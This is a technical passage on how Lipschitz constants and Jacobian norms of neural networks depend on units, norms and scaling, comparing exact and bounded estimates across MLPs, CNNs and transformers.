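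Scaling up the logits can raise or lower the slope of the softmax probabilities, depending on the input. A classifier with one logit z gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the slope of p with respect to the input is p(1 − p) times the slope of z. Suppose that z has slope 1 everywhere and equals 2 at some input. Then p is 0.88 and its slope is 0.105. If we multiply the logit by 5, its value becomes 10 and its slope 5, but p is so close to 1 that the slope of p drops to 0.00023. At the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, the same scaling raises the slope of p.

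| | Slope of p where the score was 2 | Largest slope of p anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Logit multiplied by 5 | 0.00023 | 1.25 |

The mean slope and the Lipschitz constant of the probability diverge when most inputs are far from the boundary. If every input has an original score of 2 or −2, for example, the mean slope falls by a factor of more than 450 while the Lipschitz constant grows fivefold. The mean does not always fall, because inputs with original scores between about −0.6 and 0.6 become more sensitive. If the scores were spread evenly along a long interval around zero, the mean would hardly change, since p would still climb from 0 to 1 over that interval.

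Training tends to produce that situation. Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower this loss by enlarging its logits. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) proved that if the training loss goes to zero, the Lipschitz constant of the logits must go to infinity. In their test on the MNIST digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs (passes through the training data), while validation accuracy stayed at about 99 percent.

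The softmax slope also collapses in practice. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs. As the logits grew, the norm of the softmax Jacobian at the training images fell towards zero. They point out that the Lipschitz constant cannot also have fallen towards zero, because the network still gave different labels to different images. A softmax Jacobian norm taken at data points therefore partly measures confidence.

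### A norm that ignores the units of the inputs

One way to remove the dependence on input units is to let the data set the unit of length. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. The covariance-weighted Jacobian norm is

$$\|J\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(J\,\Sigma\,J^T)} = \|J S\|_F ,$$

where S is any square root of the covariance, meaning any matrix with SSᵀ = Σ. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) defines the general form, a Frobenius norm weighted by any positive semidefinite matrix. Unlike the ordinary Frobenius norm, the covariance-weighted norm measures the average response to noise that varies in the same directions as the data, and for a linear network its square is the total variance of the outputs over the dataset.

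Now map the inputs by an invertible matrix A. The Jacobian becomes JA⁻¹ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so

$$J'\Sigma' J'^T = JA^{-1}\,A\Sigma A^T\,(A^{-1})^T J^T = J\Sigma J^T .$$

The whole matrix is unchanged, and so is its trace. If the four inputs to networks A and B start out uncorrelated with variance 1, multiplying the first input by 10 raises its standard deviation to 10. This exactly offsets the smaller first entry of each gradient, so the weighted norms stay at 2 and 1.8.

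This norm gives little weight to directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose one pixel has a standard deviation of only 0.001 and varies independently of the other pixels, and the network's gradient there is 100. The pixel adds only 0.01 to the squared norm, yet an attacker who moves it by 0.1 shifts the output by 10. So the weighted norm may be a reasonable predictor of performance on new data from the same source, but it is a poor guide to robustness against attacks, since attackers do not have to follow the data's covariance. The norm also depends on the dataset used to compute Σ, and multiplying the logits by a constant still multiplies the norm by that constant.

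The invariance also covers only linear maps and shifts. A nonlinear change, such as adjusting the contrast curve of an image, stretches the input space differently at different points, and a single covariance matrix cannot correct for that. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) criticizes Novak and colleagues' Jacobian norm for depending on scale and proposes a measure that stays the same under any smooth invertible change of coordinates. It measures perturbations with a metric tensor instead of Euclidean length. A metric tensor is a rule for lengths that can vary from point to point and transforms along with the coordinates.

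### Dividing by the margin

Generalization bounds must also account for scale. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that scaling up the weights can enlarge every margin. A bound that depended only on the margin would therefore be useless, because it would shrink towards zero while the network made the same errors.

The standard remedy comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Their theorem holds for every margin threshold γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

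$$\text{test error} \le \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\, n}\,\ln h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The first term is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, and h is the largest layer width. R is the network's spectral complexity. For weight matrices W₁ to W_D and activation functions with Lipschitz constant 1, it is

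$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{D} \|W_i\|_{2\to2}\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left(\frac{\|W_i^T\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_{2\to2}}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The first factor is the layer-product bound. In the second, ‖Wᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of the rows of Wᵢ. Multiplying a layer's weights by a nonzero constant leaves its fraction unchanged, so the second factor depends on the relative sizes of the entries in each weight matrix, not on their overall scale.

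The effect of scale depends on the combination ‖X‖₂R/γ. If we multiply the last layer by c, R and the margins both grow by a factor of c, so a threshold γ that is c times as large keeps the same share of training examples below it. If we multiply the inputs by c and divide the first layer by c to compensate, ‖X‖₂ grows and R shrinks by the same factor. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer by c and dividing another by c changes neither R nor the outputs. The normalized margin, which is each example's margin divided by ‖X‖₂R/n, stays the same under all of these changes.

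| Change | Logit Jacobian | Margin | Size of inputs | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every logit multiplied by c | multiplied by c | multiplied by c | same | same |
| Every input multiplied by c, same function | divided by c | same | multiplied by c | same |
| One input multiplied by c, same function | one column divided by c | same | depends on the data | can change |

Bartlett and colleagues' general formula subtracts a fixed reference matrix from each weight matrix in the second factor. The cancellation depends on setting these reference matrices to zero, as the formula above does, which suits plain networks. The layers of a residual network add a correction to their input, so their natural reference is the identity matrix. With that reference, scaling a layer changes its fraction.

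Uneven scaling of the inputs is the more serious problem. With four uncorrelated inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical input length is 2, so the product of input length and spectral norm is 4 for network A and 3.6 for network B. Multiplying the first input by 10 raises the typical length to 10.1 and changes the products to 2.0 for A and 15.8 for B. The ranking reverses, as it did for the plain ℓ2 norm. Margin normalization therefore corrects for one overall scale factor at the input and one at the output. The covariance-weighted norm corrects for every linear change at the input but for none at the output.

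Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalization on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained without regularization on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. The layer-product bound tracked the difference between test and training error, but it kept growing after that difference had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed the growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels. This experiment covers only one architecture; the surveys of trained networks include larger tests of margin-based measures.

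### Training again on rescaled data

The transformation law describes one fixed function in different units. A new network trained on rescaled data may compute a different function.

Some of the effect is unavoidable, because a network that fits its labels must be steep somewhere. Suppose that the outputs at two training inputs x and y are each within ℓ of their labels. The outputs then differ by at least the distance between the labels minus 2ℓ. Somewhere on the straight line from x to y, the spectral norm of the Jacobian must therefore reach at least

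$$\frac{\text{distance between labels} - 2\ell}{\text{distance between inputs}} .$$

For softmax outputs, the one-hot labels of two different classes are √2 apart. If two images of different classes are 5 apart and the network fits both perfectly, the Jacobian norm must reach at least √2/5 ≈ 0.28 somewhere on the line between them. Halving all the pixel values halves the distance between the images and raises this minimum to 0.57.

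Theorem 5.1 of MacDonald and colleagues moves this lower bound from the line between the images to the training images themselves. For N training inputs x_i with labels t_i, it states that with probability at least 1 − ε,

$$\max_i \|J(x_i)\|_{2\to2} + \max_i V_i \;\ge\; \max_{i\neq j} \frac{\|t_i-t_j\|_2 - 2\ell}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2} .$$

The correction V_i is the largest difference between the Jacobians at two points in a small ball around x_i. The balls must be large enough to cover all possible data with probability at least 1 − ε, so they shrink as N grows. The proof bounds the network's Lipschitz constant from below by the fraction, as above, and from above by the largest Jacobian norm in any of the balls.

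That upper bound requires the straight line between two data points to stay inside the balls, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose the data lie in two separate intervals, [0, 1] with label 0 and [2, 3] with label 1, and the network is flat on both and rises only in the middle of the gap. With enough data, the balls do not reach the rise, so the Jacobian and the correction are zero at every training point, although the fraction is close to 1. The theorem is sound for data that fill a convex region. For well-separated classes, the network is only guaranteed to be steep somewhere between them. The softmax collapse in VGG11 shows that it need not be steep at the training images.

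Still, the theorem predicts that bringing the labels closer together will slow the growth of the Jacobian norm. MacDonald and colleagues tested this with label smoothing, which mixes each label with the uniform distribution and so shrinks all distances between labels. Smoothing of 0.5 halves the distances, and smoothing of 0.75 cuts them to a quarter. In both VGG11 and the residual network ResNet18, the softmax Jacobian norm and the sharpness of the loss grew less with more smoothing at all three learning rates tested. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

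Rescaling the inputs gave a different pattern. MacDonald and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three layers of width 200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose values they had standardized and then multiplied by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. With both ReLU and tanh activations, smaller inputs made the Jacobian norm grow faster, as the theorem suggests, but made the sharpness grow more slowly. They explain the slower growth in sharpness by the fact that a layer's derivative with respect to its own weights is made up of the features entering the layer, which are smaller when the inputs are smaller.

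A change of units alone could produce both effects. If the networks had learned the same function of the original images, the Jacobian norm at scale 0.5 would be twice the norm at scale 1 and three times the norm at scale 1.5. The first-layer weights would be twice as large at scale 0.5 as at scale 1, so a given change to them would have half the effect, and the first layer's part of the Hessian would be a quarter as large. To test whether training on smaller inputs produces a steeper function of the original images, one would have to multiply each Jacobian norm by its scale factor before comparing them.

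The learned functions probably do differ, because the training procedure does not adapt to the units. Write c for the scale factor and U = cW₁ for the first-layer weights as they act on the original images. A gradient step on W₁ with learning rate η changes U by

$$\Delta U = -\,c^2\,\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial U}.$$

Multiplying the data by c is equivalent to leaving the data unchanged, making the initial first-layer weights c times as large, and multiplying their learning rate by c². At c = 0.5, the first-layer weights start half as large and train with a quarter of the learning rate, while at c = 1.5 their learning rate is 2.25 times as large. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by c and their learning rate by c² would undo the effect, at least for plain gradient descent without weight decay.

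### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

Some training methods keep the Lipschitz constant below a fixed limit, often 1. This limit is meaningful only relative to the units of the data, as Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) showed in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. They trained a four-layer network on 50 points from the two-moons dataset, in which two classes of points in the plane form interlocking crescents. They imposed the limit with spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. The network fitted the data badly with a limit of 1, but did much better when they raised the limit to 10 or rescaled the data.

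By the transformation law, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 on data multiplied by 10 is the same as a function with constant 10 on the original data. Rosca and colleagues describe the relation between the smoothness of the best function before and after rescaling as unclear. Their caution is justified for trained networks, since training on the original data and training on the rescaled data may find different functions.

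Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 can keep the cross-entropy loss high even when every point is classified correctly, because the limit restricts confidence and the loss penalizes low confidence. Suppose that two points of opposite classes are 0.3 apart and the network has a single logit. With a limit of 1, the logit can at best be 0.15 at one point and −0.15 at the other. Both points are on the correct side, but the network gives each correct class a probability of only 0.54. The loss is then 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each class a probability of 0.5. With a limit of 10, the logits can reach ±1.5, which raises the probability to 0.82 and lowers the loss to 0.20.

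Béthune and colleagues base their defence of Lipschitz limits on this distinction. They were responding to a general belief that networks with these limits are less expressive, for which they quote a 2018 paper by Huster, Chiang and Chadha, but their argument also applies to the two moons. Dividing the logits of any classifier with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a classifier with constant 1 that makes the same decisions, and so has the same accuracy and robustness. A limit of 1 therefore doesn't rule out any decision boundary.

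Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a temperature τ inside the cross-entropy loss. Training a network with Lipschitz constant 1 at temperature τ is the same as training one with constant τ at temperature 1. Most software sets τ to 1 by default, and they attribute part of the poor accuracy that others had reported to this default. With a suitable temperature, a small network with constant 1 reached 88.2 percent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another reached 99.96 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so limiting the constant does not stop a network from memorizing.

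*LiST* (2026) uses the same equivalence but drops the temperature and treats the Lipschitz constant as the quantity to adjust. (It follows the convention of dividing the logits by τ, so there a larger τ means a smaller constant.)

The argument removes much of the restriction, but someone still has to choose the scale, through the limit on the Lipschitz constant, the temperature or the units of the data. In Béthune and colleagues' experiments, a high temperature gave better training accuracy but a larger generalization gap and less robustness, while a low one gave a small gap but accuracy that levelled off early. The argument fails for regression, as they acknowledge, because the targets fix the scale of the outputs. For example, if the targets of two inputs that are 1 apart differ by 3, no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit both.

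### Batch normalization: rescaling inside the network

Many networks also rescale their own features between layers. Batch normalization subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of examples, and afterwards it uses stored values. With stored values it is a fixed linear map plus a shift, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, write as a diagonal matrix with entries

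$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}},$$

where γ_i is a learned scale, σ_i² the stored variance and ε a small constant. A feature with a small variance thus gets magnified, and one with a large variance gets shrunk.

Batch normalization directly after the first layer cancels a uniform rescaling of the inputs. Multiplying all the data by c multiplies both the features and their standard deviations by c, so the normalized features stay the same apart from the effect of ε. The Jacobian with respect to the inputs is still divided by c.

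Normalization can make a deep network more or less sensitive, depending on the variances. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, bounded the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant by the product of the weight norms and one factor for each normalization layer, which is small when the variances are large. For a ResNet18 with 20 such layers, trained on CIFAR-10, Than found that the factors multiply to about 10⁻²⁵. This reduces an upper bound, so the network's actual sensitivity may not fall by as much. Than also gives 10⁵⁰ as an example of the product of ResNet18's weight norms, and with that figure the bound would still be 10²⁵.

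Normalization can instead make the input Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so stretches nothing. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. Their input is a whole batch, with as many examples as features, and they measure the distance between two batches in the Frobenius norm. Their normalization divides each feature by its ℓ2 length over the batch. They prove the main theorem for networks without activation functions or mean subtraction, then extend it to networks with either one.

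Suppose a batch has two examples with two features each, (1, 1) and (0, 0), and every layer rotates the features by 30 degrees and then normalizes them. The rotation turns (1, 1) into (1.37, 0.37), and the normalization divides the features by 1.37 and 0.37, which gives (1, 1) again. The second example stays at (0, 0), so the batch passes through any number of layers unchanged.

If the second example is changed to (0, t), where t is tiny, the rotation gives (0.5t, 0.87t), and dividing by 1.37 and 0.37 gives (0.37t, 2.37t). The gap between the two features has grown from t to 2t, and it doubles at each later layer while it remains small. Twenty layers magnify it about a million times. The layer-product bound for the weights alone is 1, because it leaves out the division by 0.37. Using stored statistics from the original batch would not prevent this growth, because every layer would still divide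 by 1.37 and 0.37.

The original batch in this example has rank one because its two features are identical, and the tiny change raises the rank to two. The general proof also pairs a rank-deficient batch with a full-rank batch very close to it. Such pairs are rare. When Soleymani and colleagues measured random pairs of nearby inputs in a network with two features, the ratio of output distance to input distance stayed nearly flat with depth, even at the 95th percentile, whereas it grew exponentially for the constructed pairs.

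They also looked for the effect in a ResNet56 with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10. Independent noise on each pixel, row or column lowered accuracy much more than noise of equal energy that changed only the image's singular values and so added no new directions. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with one row per example, while the experiment changed the rank of single images. Independent pixel noise also adds fine grain that natural images lack, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to normalization.

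## Measuring the same network under several norms

Two published Lipschitz figures for the same network in different norms can differ because the network's true constants differ or because one figure is a looser bound than the other. Only an exact calculation can separate these effects, and it is feasible only for small networks.

### Exact constants for small networks

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact local ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant of a ReLU network with one output. The gradient of such a network is a product of weight matrices and switches:

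$$\nabla f(x) = W_1^T D_1(x)\, W_2^T D_2(x) \cdots D_k(x)\, c .$$

Here c holds the output weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Finding the Lipschitz constant over a region means finding the on/off pattern with the largest gradient norm among those that inputs in the region produce.

LipMIP writes this search as a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Multiplying a number z by a switch a is not a linear operation, but if z lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, four linear inequalities have the same effect:

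$$z - u(1-a) \le y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad l\,a \le y \le u\,a .$$

The constraints force y to equal z when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0. Similar constraints can encode absolute values and maxima, so the program can include the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient. It can't include the ℓ2 norm, because that involves squares.

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to evaluate methods that need less computation. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 units to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST. They measured the ℓ∞ constant over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 and the ℓ1 constant over ℓ1 balls of radius 0.1, so both the norm and the region change. The table gives each method's average error relative to the exact value.

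| Method | Type | Error, ℓ∞ constant | Error, ℓ1 constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradient norms | lower bound | −42% | −44% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | −38% |
| LipLP (LipMIP with fractional switches) | upper bound | +39% | +43% |
| FastLip (an interval for each quantity) | upper bound | +63% | +43% |
| LipSDP (converted from ℓ2) | upper bound | +114% | +16,147% |
| SeqLip (converted from ℓ2) | estimate | +120% | +16,560% |
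| Layer product | upper bound | +213% | +961% |

The layer product is about 3 times the exact value in ℓ∞ and 11 times in ℓ1. LipSDP and SeqLip have ℓ1 errors of more than 16,000 percent, mostly because of a mistake in converting between norms. Both methods bound the ℓ2 constant, and Jordan and Dimakis multiplied these bounds by √784 = 28, the square root of the number of pixels, to get bounds in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The factor is necessary for ℓ∞ but not for ℓ1, because the ℓ1 constant is the largest absolute entry of a gradient, which never exceeds the gradient's ℓ2 length. Without the factor, the ℓ1 errors fall to about 480 and 495 percent.

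The same correction changes which method looks best. On random networks with 16 inputs, the reported ℓ1 error was 560 percent for LipSDP and 168 percent for FastLip and LipLP. Dividing LipSDP's value by √16 = 4 lowers its error to 65 percent.

In the ℓ∞ column, the layer product is 28 times the product of the spectral norms but only 3.1 times the exact value. The exact ℓ∞ constant therefore averages at least 9 times the product of the spectral norms, and so at least 9 times the ℓ2 constant over the same region. A gradient whose ℓ1 norm is 9 times its ℓ2 norm has at least 81 nonzero entries, so these networks respond to a substantial share of the 784 pixels.

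*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a robustness score that works for any ℓp norm. CLEVER samples gradients in batches, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest gradient norm in the region. In Jordan and Dimakis's test, it underestimated the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant by 37 percent even with 512,000 gradients. A radius computed from that estimate would be about 59 percent too large. On networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, CLEVER overestimated the ℓ∞ constant by 28 percent. Because the estimate can be too high or too low, the score is not a guarantee in any norm.

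These experiments are less informative about how networks rank. For 5,000 random networks with ten inputs, Jordan and Dimakis plotted the distributions of the exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants and found the ℓ1 constants much more tightly clustered. Some of this is expected, because a network's ℓ1 constant is never larger than its ℓ∞ constant and can be ten times smaller. Two separate histograms also cannot show whether individual networks changed rank between the norms.

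The faster methods can misrank networks even when the norm stays fixed. Their absolute errors grew during training. When Jordan and Dimakis widened the hidden layers, the exact constant rose only a little, while the estimates rose much further above it. If such bounds were used to compare a narrow network with a wide one, the apparent difference in sensitivity would mostly come from the bounds being looser for the wide network.

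### Bounds from the weights in ℓ1 and ℓ∞

For larger networks, Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive upper bounds that are tighter than the layer product and work specifically in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W₁DW₀, where D again holds the switches. They write D as ½(I + Z), where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. The Jacobian then splits into a fixed part, ½W₁W₀, and a part that depends on the input, ½W₁ZW₀. No entry of W₁ZW₀ can exceed the matching entry of |W₁||W₀|, the product of the weight matrices with all minus signs removed. This gives the bound

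$$K_4 = \tfrac12\Big(\|W_1W_0\| + \big\|\,|W_1|\,|W_0|\,\big\|\Big).$$

Removing the signs doesn't change the norm in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because the 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms depend only on the absolute values of the entries. In ℓ2, it can increase the norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, and removing the minus sign raises it to 2. For deeper networks, the same expansion has 2^ℓ terms, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers.

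One of their test functions shows how a bound can depend on the norm when the true constant does not. The hat function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, with slopes 2 and −2. It has one input and one output, so its Lipschitz constant is 2 in every norm. Pintore and Després write it as a ReLU network in two ways:

| First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | K₄ | Layer product, ℓ1 | Layer product, ℓ2 | Layer product, ℓ∞ |
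|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | −1, −1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4 | 1, −1 | 4 | 6 | 6.3 | 8 |

In the second row, the layer product varies with the norm, although the function's sensitivity is the same in every norm. The gap between the layer product and the true constant can also grow quickly with depth. Pintore and Després chained copies of the first version into a network that approximates x². With six hidden layers, the network's true constant is 1.98. K₄ matches this exactly, while the layer product is 2,049.

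The next experiment used nine convolutional networks trained on MNIST, with three architectures each trained at three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Model A has one average-pooling layer and one max-pooling layer, Model B has two max-pooling layers, and Model C is Model B with twice as many filters and hidden units. All nine networks had test accuracy between 95 and 98 percent.

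| Model | Weight decay | Layer product, ℓ1 | K₄, ℓ1 | Layer product, ℓ∞ | K₄, ℓ∞ | K₄, ratio of ℓ∞ to ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2,172 | 235 | 76,020 | 8,197 | 35 |
| B | none | 8,916 | 995 | 392,500 | 33,280 | 33 |
| C | none | 13,480 | 1,216 | 638,800 | 38,320 | 32 |
| A | 0.001 | 754 | 93 | 24,280 | 2,777 | 30 |
| B | 0.001 | 2,686 | 361 | 84,090 | 10,890 | 30 |
| C | 0.001 | 4,436 | 422 | 150,000 | 11,310 | 27 |
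| A | 0.01 | 156 | 27 | 3,678 | 642 | 23 |
| B | 0.01 | 428 | 102 | 11,510 | 2,294 | 23 |
| C | 0.01 | 774 | 123 | 20,600 | 2,307 | 19 |

The layer product is 4 to 11 times K₄ in ℓ1 and 5 to 17 times K₄ in ℓ∞. Ranking the nine networks by K₄ gives nearly the same order in both norms. Only two of the 36 pairs switch order. Model A with weight decay 0.001 has a lower K₄ than Models B and C with weight decay 0.01 in ℓ1, but a higher one in ℓ∞. The order changes little because the ratio between the bounds in the two norms varies by a factor of less than 2 across the networks, while the ℓ1 bounds vary by a factor of 44.

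In all three models, the ratio falls as weight decay gets stronger. Increasing weight decay from 0 to 0.01 divides Model C's bound by 10 in ℓ1 and by 17 in ℓ∞, so the apparent benefit of weight decay depends on the norm.

The ℓ∞ figures also contain an avoidable error from max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. If every value in the window changes by at most ε, so does the maximum, so the true ℓ∞ constant of max pooling is 1. Pintore and Després's formula replaces the maximum with a sum over the window, which has an ℓ∞ constant of 4 for the two-by-two windows in their worked examples. In ℓ1, this replacement adds no error.

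If the trained networks also use two-by-two windows, the ℓ∞ layer products are 4 times too large for Model A and 16 times too large for Models B and C. Without weight decay, correcting this lowers Model B's product to about 24,500, below its K₄ of 33,280. The corrected product is smaller than K₄ in five of the six networks with two max-pooling layers. With either strength of weight decay, the correction also makes Model B's ℓ∞ product smaller than Model A's (5,256 against 6,070, and 719 against 920), although Model B's ℓ1 product is about three times as large. The near-perfect agreement between the norms may therefore be partly due to how the bound treats pooling.

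Pintore and Després also built each max-pooling layer out of pairwise maxima, which raised K₄ in ℓ∞ from 38,320 to 286 million for Model C without weight decay. The choice of formula can thus matter far more than the norm.

### Semidefinite bounds for ℓ∞ perturbations

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, give a bound whose worst possible error is known in advance, at least for networks with one hidden layer. They take the largest gradient norm over all patterns of switches, including patterns that no input produces. With first-layer weights W and output weights u, this is

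$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}^n} \|W^T \mathrm{diag}(u)\, y\|_q ,$$

where q is 1 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 2 for ℓ2 perturbations.

For q = 1, the problem is closely related to the ∞→1 norm and is also NP-hard. Wang and colleagues rewrite the switches as signs, then replace each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with the inner product of two vectors. This gives a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Grothendieck proved an inequality in the 1950s that implies the program's maximum is at most 1.783 times the original one. For ℓ2 perturbations, a related inequality gives a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. For ℓ1 perturbations, no relaxation is needed, because one can take each input coordinate separately and turn on either all the units that raise its derivative or all those that lower it.

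Wang and colleagues extended the ℓ∞ program to deeper networks, but the extension lacks the original's error guarantee. They tested it on MNIST classifiers. The table gives ℓ∞ constants for the score of the digit 8.

| Network | Largest of 200,000 sampled gradient norms | Semidefinite bound | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 175 | 185 | 579 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 307 | 425 | 2,697 |
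| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82 million |

For the smallest network, sampling and a search over every activation pattern both give 175. Since sampling gives a lower bound and the full search gives an upper bound, 175 is the true Lipschitz constant. The semidefinite bound for this network is 6 percent too high, and the product of the layer norms is too high by a factor of 3.3.

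All three columns rank the networks in the same order, but the ratios between networks differ widely. The deepest network is 6 times as sensitive as the smallest by sampling, 45 times by the semidefinite bound and about 142,000 times by the layer product. When networks have different depths, the differences between their layer products mostly reflect depth.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an ℓ2 bound converted to ℓ∞ is too loose to be useful. Jordan and Dimakis found a more modest gap on small networks, where the converted LipSDP bound was 2.1 times the exact ℓ∞ constant on MNIST and 1.4 times on the networks with ten inputs. The conversion loses little when the gradient is spread evenly over the inputs. However, Wang and colleagues note that Jordan and Dimakis used LipSDP-Network, a version that Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 can fail to give an upper bound.

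### Transformers

A transformer takes a sequence of N positions, each with a vector of d features, so a norm on the sequence has to combine changes across positions as well as across features. Suppose a layer copies the vector at the first position to every position. If that vector changes by 1, all N outputs change by 1. The layer's Lipschitz constant is √N if we measure the whole sequence in ℓ2, but only 1 if we take the largest change at any position.

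Kim and colleagues found the same dependence in an attention layer that they designed to have a finite global constant. The layer compares positions by squared distance instead of dot product. For N positions, their upper bound on its constant grows like log N in ℓ∞ and like √N log N in ℓ2. A limit on the ℓ2 constant that seems mild for short texts can therefore become severe for long ones.

Ordinary dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only on bounded inputs, whatever the norm. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) cap the size of the vectors that enter the network and constrain every weight matrix after each training step. They also remove layer normalization and replace the residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input, with a weighted average of the two. They use the weight norms to bound first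 the size of the activations at each layer and then the Lipschitz constant of each block.

They measure a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its ℓ2 norm divided by √d, and a sequence by the largest RMS size at any position. The operator norm of a weight matrix in these units is

$$\|W\|_{\mathrm{RMS}\to\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}}\;\|W\|_{2\to2} .$$

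The RMS norm removes the part of the spectral norm that comes only from width. A layer that copies each of 256 features four times has spectral norm 2, because the output has four times as many entries of the same size. Its RMS norm is 1, because copying doesn't change the typical size of an entry. Taking the largest value over positions similarly removes the effect of sequence length.

In a plain chain of layers, the square-root width factors cancel from one layer to the next, leaving only those for the network's input and output widths. Switching from spectral to RMS norms therefore multiplies the layer product by the same number for all networks that share these two widths, so their ranking by layer product cannot change.

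Newhouse and colleagues trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 and reached 60 percent validation accuracy. At 145 million parameters, on text from the internet, small bounds became expensive:

| Largest RMS norm allowed per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 (smooth cap on singular values) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 8 (spectral normalization) | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
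| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| No limit (baseline) | none | 39.4% |

The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. Its actual behaviour was far from the worst case. Its largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

No change of norm would make a bound like 10²⁶⁴ informative. For a sequence of 1,000 positions, measuring the whole sequence in ℓ2 could raise or lower the true constant by a factor of at most 32, apart from a fixed factor for the input and output widths. The bound is so large because it multiplies worst cases over many layers. It is also of little use for ranking the models, since the two middle models differ by 24 orders of magnitude in their bounds and by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy.

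Small bounds can be more informative. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to about 45 percent accuracy. The networks' RMS bounds were 15.2 and 7,619, which correspond to ℓ2 bounds of 0.87 and 435 for 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as ℓ2 attacks grew stronger, but the two were also trained with different optimizers.

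### From a constant to a guaranteed radius

Luo and colleagues' formula for the guaranteed radius contains a factor of 2^(1−1/p), which comes from the output norm. Suppose a perturbation of size ε changes the scores by a vector Δ, whose size is at most Lε. The lead of class i over class j changes by Δ_i − Δ_j. If the ℓ2 norm of Δ is at most Lε, this difference is at most √2·Lε, which happens when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm, each score can move by the full Lε, so the lead can shrink by 2Lε. A margin of m therefore guarantees the radii

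$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L_{p\to2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m}{2\,L_{p\to\infty}} .$$

With a margin of 1, the two CIFAR-10 networks above would have guaranteed ℓ2 radii of 0.82 and 0.0016, in the units of their inputs. Their actual radii differ by less, because the network with the smaller Lipschitz bound also makes less confident predictions.

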